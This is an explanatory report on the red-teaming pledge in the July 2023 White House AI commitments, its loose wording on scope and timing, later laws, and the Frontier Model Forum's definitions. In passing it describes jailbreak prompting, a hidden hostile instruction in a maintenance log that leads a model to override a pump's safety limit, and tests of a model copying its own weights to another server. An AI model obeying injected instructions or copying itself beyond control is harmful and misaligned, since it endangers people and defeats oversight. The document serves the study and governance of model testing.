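# Red-teaming in the July 2023 White House AI commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

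## What did the companies promise the White House about red-teaming?

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release their most powerful models. The first was to red-team those models, which means having people deliberately attack a model, as a criminal or a hostile state might, to find its failures early. The companies promised to use both their own staff (internal red-teaming) and outsiders (external red-teaming). Nine more companies signed over the following year. Four of the original seven also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has since tried to define red-teaming.

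### Where the term comes from

Red-teaming began as a military exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Cold War, when the US military assigned some of its own people to play the Soviet side and probe its defences. Computer security then borrowed the method. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems, and other organisations later hired professionals to break into their networks and buildings and report how they had done it.

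Red-teaming a language model involves much less breaking into systems than earlier red-teaming did. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a tester who mostly types prompts, looking for wording that gets past the developer's restrictions (a "jailbreak") and draws out hate speech, private data or a confident falsehood. By October 2023, the term covered any programme that let people try prompts to see which ones produced bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023).

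The companies had already been red-teaming their models for a while. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic published 38,961 recorded attacks on its models. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes repeated rounds in which testers attacked a model and developers then refined it. After each round, Meta measured how many prompts per tester per hour still drew an answer that broke its rules. For one small model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

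### Who signed, and when

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Talks had begun in May, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023), a CNN report, described several months of back-and-forth between the companies and the White House. Officials also consulted AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry and twenty other governments.

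Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House announced them in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

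### The first commitment, clause by clause

The companies in the July 2023 group agreed to a short White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the first of its eight pledges, they commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product a developer builds around it, with its filters, tools and standing instructions. Testing the model and testing the system can give different results, because a filter may block an answer that the model alone would have given.

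The signatories agreed that robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products, maintaining public confidence and guarding against serious threats to national security. They also called "model safety and capability evaluations, including red teaming" an open area of scientific inquiry. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, whether or not anyone plays the attacker. The companies thus treated red-teaming as one of several kinds of test, and they promised to advance the research as well as apply it.

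The companies' central promise is to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime". The word "regime" suggests a standing programme with its own methods and people, rather than a brief round of testing before launch. The adjectives seem to mean that a company would run several kinds of test, assign each to people who know the subject, and test in enough depth to find things a casual user would not.

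The regime has to include "drawing on independent domain experts". Such experts have knowledge that most software engineers lack. A virologist, for example, can tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory. Outside experts can also be more independent than staff. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red-team their own company's products may be in no position to refuse a request, and may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had already brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services.

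These commitments apply to "all major public releases of new models within scope". For the companies that signed in July, a model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than any the industry had released. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet released the same day, is clearest about timing. Under it, the companies test their systems before release, and independent experts carry out part of the testing.

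The September group signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its red-teaming pledge uses nearly the same wording but adds two qualifications. Red-teaming must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and the companies have to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification suits a group that included Adobe, which makes design software, and Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, because the developer of an image generator, for example, has little reason to test whether it can copy itself onto another computer. The September text also has its own scope rule, which compares a new model with the signing company's best existing one.

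### The five risk areas

Both groups promised to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk when designing their tests.

Biological, chemical and radiological weapons come first. Testers check whether a model makes them easier to develop, design, acquire or use. For example, a biologist might pose as someone with a little training and bad intentions, ask the model why a step in growing a pathogen keeps failing, and then judge the reply. A reply that only repeats a textbook would hardly help an attacker, but one that finds the mistake and saves months of work would be a serious finding.

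On cybersecurity, the companies promised to examine whether a model can help find weaknesses in software, exploit them, or support an actual operation. A tester might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it spots the flaw, writes working attack code, and uses that code to move through a practice network. The companies added that defenders need the same skills, so it might be appropriate to leave such capabilities in a product. When an attack succeeds in a test, the company therefore still has to judge whether the skill would help attackers or defenders more.

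The third area is "system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems. OpenAI had published an example four months earlier in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a set of tools, including a program that plans chemical syntheses, to search for compounds similar to a given one, propose alternatives sold in a commercial catalogue, and buy them. By chaining the tools together, the red-teamer found alternatives that were for sale. The test examined what the model could do with tools, beyond producing text about chemicals. For physical systems, a tester might connect a model to a simulated water pump and check whether a hostile instruction hidden in a maintenance log leads it to override a safety limit.

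The fourth area is self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. The worry is that a company could switch off its own copy of a model but not one running somewhere else. A tester could give the model an account on an isolated computer and record which steps it completes without help: finding the files that hold its trained parameters (its "weights"), renting or breaking into another server, moving the files there and starting the copy. Partial success matters too, because if a model fails only at the last step, its successor may complete it.

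The last area is societal risks, "such as bias and discrimination". A tester can reveal some kinds of bias by submitting the same job application under different names and comparing how the model rates each one. White House officials at the time also placed privacy in this area. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) described a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, where thousands of people tried to make the companies' language models misbehave. Mislove tied the event to the commitments and concluded that external red-teaming could find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as threats to safety and security.

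In the same pledge, the companies promised to support the testing with research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on making their systems harder to misuse.

### Three pledges that complete the promise

Three of the other seven commitments directly concern red-teaming. Without them, each company could have tested by its own standards and kept the results to itself.

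Under the second commitment, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices, including for red-teaming. As an example of a shared standard, they gave the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members of such a forum could also warn one another about new dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round the safeguards meant to stop a model from causing harm. Five days after making the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien say in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the launch lent weight to the pledges.

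In the fourth commitment, the companies accepted that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming" and promised to reward outsiders who find and responsibly report them. They could offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report security flaws. In external red-teaming, the company picks the experts and usually sets the task, whereas a bounty is open to people the company doesn't know and continues after release.

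In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release in scope, describing the model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's effects on fairness, bias and other societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing done to help judge whether the model was fit to deploy. The companies promised to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only to the extent they could do so responsibly. In the first commitment, they also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, so readers should be able to learn how a company tested a model as well as what it found.

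### What was new, and what the White House wanted from it

These companies already had experience with red-teaming and with outside testers. OpenAI had used its 50 experts and had let ARC (the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit) test GPT-4 for what it called risky emergent behaviours. Meta's more than 350 testers for Llama 2 included employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Diamond reported that most of the seven companies already ran internal exercises, but that they had never before all committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. White House officials conceded that some companies were already doing some of what they had just promised, but argued that the commitments as a whole would raise the standard across the industry.

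They also presented the pledges as temporary. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go", and officials repeatedly used the phrase "bridge to regulation" with reporters. Reed said external red-teaming would help "pave the way for government oversight and regulation", and that a public regulator or licensing body might eventually take over the testing that outside experts had begun. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments real and concrete, and a promising step, but added that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight.

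In both texts, the companies say they intend to keep the commitments in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. OpenAI reprinted the July list in full in *Moving AI governance forward*, where its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, presented the pledges as "specific and concrete practices" for governments then considering new laws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced additional commitments, including support for a licensing regime for highly capable models, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023).

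President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. It directed NIST to develop rules for red-team tests and, as Axios reported, called on certain developers to submit all their red-team safety results for government review before releasing a new model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

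## How much did the promise leave open?

After Biden's order was revoked, the companies' own wording became the best guide to what they had still committed to do, though it is only a rough guide. Someone auditing a company against the first commitment would need to know which tests count, how many are enough, who qualifies as an outsider, when the testing must finish, and which models the commitment covers.

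In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories on their public record. They found no criteria in the commitments that could settle whether a company had done enough, so they wrote their own. Two of them scored every company separately, and their first scores differed on 117 of 480 judgements across the eight pledges. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

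### What counts, and how much is enough

Neither the July text nor the September one defines red-teaming, so readers supplied their own definitions. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes red-teaming as simulated attacks or misuse that help a company plan its defences. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a summary by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as adversarial techniques for exploiting a system's deficiencies. SSTI, a nonprofit that works on technology policy, described it as testing done without the knowledge of the team that built the system. The outside experts who tested GPT-4 would probably not count under SSTI's definition, since OpenAI recruited them and used their findings.

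The White House was no more consistent in its wording. The companies promised "red-teaming" in the first commitment and the results of "adversarial testing" in the sixth, while officials wrote "security testing" in the fact sheet. All three terms may have meant the same thing. But if a company gave its model a fixed virology exam, which is a capability evaluation, an auditor could not tell from the text whether it also counted as red-teaming.

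The amount of testing required is just as uncertain. One company might pay three contractors to type prompts for two days, while another might give fifty specialists three months with an unfiltered version of the model. The second is plainly closer to a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime, but the text sets no minimum that the first clearly fails to meet. The phrase "models or systems" also lets a company test only the finished product, with its filters on.

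The eight pledges also set no pass mark for testing, and none requires a company to fix what its testers find or to hold back a model that does badly.

### Who counts as an outsider

On a literal reading, one paid consultant would probably not be enough, because the text calls for "independent domain experts" in the plural, but two might be. The text also calls for both internal and external red-teaming, although JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023), a legal summary, words this as "internal and/or external".

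"Independent" is harder to pin down. Payment alone need not disqualify a tester, since financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. More important are whether testers can choose what to attack, how much access they get, and whether they can publish an unwelcome result. The commitments don't specify any of this. Even "drawing on" experts is loose, since a company could ask a virologist to comment on its test plan without giving her access to the model. In the fact sheet, independent experts carry out part of the testing, which rules this out, but their part could be very small. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reported scepticism at the time, largely because the pledge gave no detail on what the testing would look like or who would do it.

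The companies that signed in September also have to keep their red-teaming consistent with their contractual obligations. A company writes the contracts with its own testers, so it could in principle narrow the promise by including a strict confidentiality clause.

### Before release, or only around it

The preamble to the July text gives companies a duty to make sure products are "safe before introducing them to the public", and includes external testing in that duty. The White House fact sheets of July and September both place the testing "before their release". *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists it as "pre-deployment" testing. The operative clause is weaker because it promises a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" without saying that the testing must come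 before release. A company that launched a model on Monday and finished its outside testing on Friday would break the promise as officials described it, but could argue that it had kept the promise as written.

That argument has some merit, since the list of commitments begins after the preamble and the fact sheets are the government's summaries of what the companies agreed. But in the sixth commitment the companies promise to publish the results of adversarial testing done "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and a test can hardly inform that decision after the model is out. The companies therefore seem to have promised some red-teaming before release. It is unclear whether all of it had to happen by then, and whether the outsiders' part did. The case for testing before release is a little weaker for the companies that signed the September text, which has no preamble.

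The sixth commitment has no deadline for publication, so a report published months after a launch would satisfy its literal wording. This problem arose in 2025 over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company also decides which tests of dangerous capabilities it can responsibly disclose, so a reader who finds no result for, say, self-replication cannot tell whether the company withheld the result or never ran the test.

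Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to inform the public about what they did. In the July fact sheet, officials promised to "remind these companies of their responsibilities", but that administration left office in January 2025. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had raised the problem within days of the announcement. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called for ways companies could prove they had done enough, since doing something on paper is very different from doing it well.

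Davis Wright Tremaine found one possible legal basis for enforcing the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has treated broken public promises as such. It could pursue a company that claimed to have used outside testers but had used none, but it would have a much harder time pursuing one that had done only a little testing, because the promise doesn't specify how much is required.

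### Which models were in scope

The July scope rule covers only models that are "overall more powerful" than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the examples. The September rule covers only models that are "overall more powerful" than "the current most advanced model produced by ...".

Suppose that overall power were a single score, and that GPT-4 scored 85. A company whose best model so far scores 60 releases a new one that scores 75. The July rule covers only models more powerful than GPT-4, so the company would not be committed to red-teaming the new model. It would be under the September rule, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. If Amazon, which signed in July, and Cohere, which signed in September, had each gone from 60 to 75, only Cohere would have been committed to red-teaming its new model.

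The July rule is harder to apply because "current" could mean either July 2023 or the day of release. The first reading fixes the bar at 85, while the second raises it whenever any company releases a stronger model. The table shows four imaginary releases under both readings. For the September rule, "current" is assumed to mean the day of release.

| New model's score | Maker's best so far | Strongest model already public | July rule, bar fixed in July 2023 | July rule, bar set on release day | September rule |
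|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 85 | Out | Out | In |
| 90 | 80 | 95 | In | Out | In |
| 88 (a cheaper version of the maker's best) | 95 | 95 | In | Out | Out |
| 97 | 99 (not released) | 95 | In | In | Out |

If the bar moves as models improve, the July commitment applies only to a company that takes the lead. Everyone behind it could release powerful models without having to red-team them, even if those models were far more dangerous than GPT-4. If the bar is fixed, the commitment covers any model that beats the best of 2023, which will eventually include small, cheap ones. The list of named models favours a fixed bar, but the list is only an example and "frontier" normally means a line that moves, so the text doesn't settle which reading is right.

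The last row follows from the September wording, in which the comparison is with models the company has "produced", whether or not it has released them. A company with a stronger unreleased model could therefore release the most powerful model the public had ever used and still be out of scope.

The commitments also give no way to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful." A model might be better than GPT-4 at writing code and worse at chemistry. Fist noted that the July rule left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also narrower systems, whatever their risks. It also left out models that were already public. Meta had released Llama 2 that week, and Paul Scharre, Fist's colleague, observed that an uncensored version of one variant was online within a day.

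### When the promise ends

The companies only "intend" to keep the pledges until regulations cover "substantially the same issues". The clause does not specify whose regulations count, though the July preamble mentions bipartisan legislation, which suggests that the White House had American federal law in mind. The clause also does not specify whether a law on red-teaming alone would end the other seven pledges, but such a law should not be enough, since the clause treats the commitments as a single block.

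The closest match so far is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act's definition of that risk includes public health, security and fundamental rights, so it covers most of the five areas in the White House text. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market. But it allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, whereas the companies had promised the White House both. Confidentiality rules also protect the information regulators obtain under Article 55, so that information is a poor substitute for a public report. The Act also binds the companies only for models they offer in Europe.

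California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, is a US law, but it matches the pledge less closely. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when they deploy a model, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. They do not have to use red-teaming, and a developer could presumably report that no outsiders took part. The law also covers only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it leaves out bias and discrimination. It could replace part of the reporting pledge, but not the whole list.

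No federal law came close by early December 2026. The White House did not treat Biden's order as a candidate either. It called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" when Apple signed them, nine months after the order. When Trump rescinded the order, developers no longer had to give the government red-team results. The pledges were separate, and as Wang and colleagues note, the repeal did not undo them.

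Trump's own measures have been voluntary. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The framework asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Later that month the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working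 with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Congress had only proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later texts. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Either of the first two could plausibly meet the end-date clause for red-teaming, though most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect.

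The clause has probably not been triggered, so the 2023 pledges remain in effect by their own terms. A company could reasonably argue otherwise, at least in Europe, and it could also point out that "intend" is a weak word.

### How far the looseness was justified

There was a serious case for vague wording in 2023. The companies and the White House agreed that testing was an open area of scientific inquiry, and outside researchers thought so too. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, wrote that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. A rule requiring a thousand hours of typed prompts would have suited the chatbots of the day but missed much of what can go wrong when a model runs tools by itself. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other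 than minimising legal risk.

Loose wording also let the companies commit quickly, two years before Article 55 of the EU AI Act applied. Few qualified outsiders were available. Even in 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed mandatory third-party audits until 2030 to give a "nascent" auditing industry time to grow.

Wang and colleagues, however, warn that a company can sign a voluntary promise, change nothing, and still look as if it has acted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups made a similar complaint in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

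The scientific defence justifies well why the promise set no amount of testing, since nobody knew how many hours of which attacks would make a model safe to release. It justifies the missing definition fairly well, and it also explains why the companies did not promise to use one standard method. It does much less to justify the other gaps. A company does not need a mature science of testing to publish its report on launch day, name its outside testers and how it paid them, or disclose which tests were unfinished, and it needs only a date to define "current".

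SB 53 shows that a text can leave the method open and still set firm requirements. Developers choose how to assess their models, but they have a deadline for reporting and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The September 2026 accord is closer to the older pattern. Its six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no date by which the auditors must finish. Inexperience is a weak explanation, since four of the six had signed the July 2023 commitments and had more than three years' experience of outside testing by then.

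## How has the Frontier Model Forum defined red-teaming?

The companies' second commitment was to set up or join a body that would develop shared standards, including for red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum was the natural body to resolve what the commitments had left open. It has published at least four definitions of red-teaming since 2023, and the later ones are narrower and clearer than the first. None of them specifies how much testing is enough or requires outsiders to do any of it.

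### The founding and the members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to identify best practices, coordinate safety research and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They planned to begin with a public library of evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). *Frontier Model Forum* does not mention red-teaming or the pledges the companies had made at the White House five days earlier. The closest topic it lists is "adversarial robustness", a model's ability to withstand attack, which is one of several research topics.

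Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) has a table of members' policies that covers the same six companies. The table includes every July 2023 signatory except Inflection, and none of the nine companies that signed later. The Forum's definitions therefore come from a much smaller group than the one that made the commitments.

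### The October 2023 definition

The Frontier Model Forum first defined red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), published three months after the Forum's launch. The Forum acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about the term and defined it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

The phrase "structured process" in the Forum's definition excludes casual experimentation, though almost any written plan could count as structure. "Probing" is milder than "attacking", and the definition does not mention an attacker, although the Forum noted that red teams in cybersecurity emulate realistic attacks. "Systems and products" omits the word "models", which the White House text includes. The Forum almost certainly did not mean to exclude models, since its own examples include tests of them.

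The last part of the definition covers three things. A harmful capability is something the model can do, such as working out why a pathogen won't grow. A harmful output is something it has produced, such as an insult. An infrastructural threat is presumably a weakness in the data, computers or software around the model. CSET has complained that narrow definitions concentrate on misuse and malfunction and neglect security, including the risk that hackers steal the model. The Forum's wording avoids this problem, but none of the four case studies in its brief describes a test of data or infrastructure.

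The definition excludes very little. A fixed virology exam would count because it is a structured way to look for a harmful capability, and so would a set of questions that one program writes and another grades. A study of how much better people perform with a model's help would probably fall outside, because it tests the people as much as the system. Fixing the problems found also falls outside, although the Forum described a cycle in which findings guide larger measurements and new safeguards, and the developer then tests again. The definition doesn't specify who must do the testing, so a company could satisfy it using only its own staff, whereas the White House pledge also calls for outside testers.

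### Four case studies

Most of the Forum's 2023 brief describes exercises that its four founders had already run. Microsoft's began in October 2022, when the company learned of GPT-4 and gathered more than 20 of its own experts from fields including law, policy, engineering and security. They explored the model before Microsoft added any safeguards, trying to find as many kinds of failure as they could. They also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them. Later, more than 50 staff experts tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. Although they started with a list of risks from the first exercise, they still found new ones, which is good evidence for testing both the model and the finished system.

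OpenAI started recruiting outsiders to test GPT-4 in August 2022. The Forum says there were 41, although OpenAI had given the number as more than 50 in its own technical report. Their fields ranged from nuclear risk and chemistry to education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI called the exercise very useful but not a comprehensive evaluation, and said some of the risks remained.

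Google DeepMind used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot version of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and a scoring model to pick out the harmful replies. The researchers looked for offensive language, leaked data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups. The model's questions drew offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written for earlier studies. The Forum says about 500,000 questions "elicited offensive responses", but that may be the total number the model wrote, including those that drew no offensive reply.

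Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. It first worked with such experts to define the most important threats, the barriers that normally stop an attacker, and tasks that would show whether a model could overcome those barriers. The experts then questioned the model at length through a secure interface without the monitoring used on Anthropic's public products. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though rarely in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic used what it learned to build repeatable tests.

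| Exercise | Who tested | What they tested | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | Over 20, then over 50, staff experts | GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards, then the product with them | Any new risk or kind of failure |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside experts | Early versions, and versions with unfinished safeguards | A risk that called for more research or testing |
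| Google DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | A chatbot version of the model | A reply that a scoring model rated harmful |
| Anthropic, biology | Biosecurity experts | A model without the public products' monitoring | Reliable help past a barrier to real harm |

The last column varies the most. DeepMind counted a single insulting reply as a finding, but Anthropic did not count a single alarming answer, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help with many tasks. If both companies reported finding ten problems through red-teaming, a reader would learn almost nothing by comparing the two numbers.

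Most of this work also predates the pledges. DeepMind published its method in 2022, and OpenAI and Microsoft were testing GPT-4 months before its release in March 2023. Anthropic's six months of work must have begun by late April 2023, since the Forum described it in October. The case studies therefore record what the companies meant by red-teaming when they signed, but they are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

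### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum did connect its work to the White House commitments in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, which accompanied the 2023 brief. The Forum announced more than $10 million for independent researchers, mainly to develop new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. It called the fund "an important part of fulfilling" the pledge to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in the companies' systems.

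The fund only loosely matches the pledge, which was about rewarding people who find problems in the companies' own products. It mostly pays for better methods, and a researcher with a grant still needs a company's permission to try a new method on an unreleased model. Some of the money came from two foundations and two wealthy individuals, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gave only the combined total, so the companies' share is unclear. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the Forum was still announcing new recipients in December 2025.

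### One method among several

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, does not use the word "red-teaming". It recommends testing for both ordinary use and deliberate abuse, because testing for only one would miss important risks. Where a developer has added safeguards to a model, the paper also calls it "essential" to test both the underlying model and the system with safeguards. This is stricter than the first White House commitment, which accepts testing either one.

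That December, the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* quoted the definition in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which called red-teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. This definition is narrower than the Forum's earlier one in one respect. A model that gives a stranger sound advice on growing a pathogen clearly has a harmful capability, but it isn't obvious that it has a flaw, since it may be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.

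The Forum then added the idea of an attacker, which its 2023 definition lacked. It said that red-teaming usually differs from a capability evaluation in how far the testers simulate a particular adversary's behaviour. Under this taxonomy, the virology exam is a benchmark, whereas a virologist who poses as a would-be attacker and presses the model after each answer is red-teaming it.

The taxonomy lists red-teaming alongside two other methods, benchmarks and controlled trials. Benchmarks produce scores that researchers can compare across models. In a controlled trial, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with, for example, only a search engine. The difference between their results shows how much the model helps. The Forum recommended red-teaming for discovering new risks and deciding which ones matter, and more systematic tests for measuring how common those risks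 are.

On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum published a separate taxonomy for biology, which defined red-team exercises differently, as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive evaluations". The exchange between a human expert and the model is a key element. DeepMind's test of Gopher, one of the Forum's examples in 2023, would fit this definition poorly because no human expert took part. The Forum acknowledged that automated versions were under development. It also listed 18 public studies and reports on AI and biological risk, and labelled six as including red-teaming and twelve as including benchmarks. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that red-teaming was less common than benchmarking in published biology tests.

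The biology work also led the Forum to consider what companies should publish. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of disclosure for tests that include red-teaming. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), developers would share some information with the public, some only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. With these tiers, the Forum attempted to specify what companies could responsibly disclose, which the White House text had left to the companies' judgment.

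By April 2025, red-teaming had become one part of a larger assessment procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough sequence. A developer first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it considers safe. If the scores leave doubt, the developer tests whether the new model can remove a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no obstacle seems to remain, the developer simulates much of an attack from start to finish. The Forum counts expert-led red-teaming among the slower methods that can give better evidence of real-world risk.

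A weaker model can therefore pass on its benchmark scores without being red-teamed. This may be consistent with the scope rule in the July commitments, but it lets developers reserve red-teaming for cases that tests requiring fewer resources don't settle. The Forum added, however, that real assessments are often more flexible than the sequence suggests.

### Outside testing "where appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum addressed outside testers most directly in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which describes three jobs they can do. They can check the developer's own tests ("confirmation"), test the model with different methods ("robustness"), or provide expertise and labour that the developer lacks ("supplementation"). The Forum put "adversarial testing" under robustness and defined it as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour. It wanted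 testers with red-teaming experience but did not make red-teaming a separate category.

This splits up what the White House text calls external red-teaming. Outsiders who try to defeat a chatbot's filters would come under robustness. Anthropic's biosecurity experts fit better under supplementation, because they worked without the public monitoring tools and supplied knowledge that an AI company would usually lack. An auditor who counted only "adversarial testing" could miss the experts' work.

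The Forum recommended outside assessment only "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and left its timing and depth to the developer. The first of the July 2023 commitments has no such condition, and the Forum's report doesn't cancel it. But all six members had signed those commitments, and two years later they jointly recommended less as good practice than they had promised.

The Forum wrote that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, that manual testing takes a lot of time, and that results depend heavily on the tester's skill. It also warned that attackers might discover the most dangerous methods only after release. These are good reasons to choose testers carefully and keep testing after launch, but weaker ones for making outside testing optional for the most powerful models. The Forum itself considered outside testing particularly valuable when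 a model nears a dangerous threshold.

### The 2026 papers

The Forum's newest definition, in its February 2026 report, applies only to cyber risks. In a red-team exercise, cybersecurity experts question a model directly to assess its weaknesses and offensive abilities, for example by asking it to help find a software flaw or deceive an employee. The Forum contrasted this with benchmarks and structured hacking challenges, because red-teamers use their own creativity to find unexpected behaviour. It described the work as mainly human but increasingly automated. This is the clearest of the four definitions about what testers do, but it sets no minimum for the number of testers or the time they spend.

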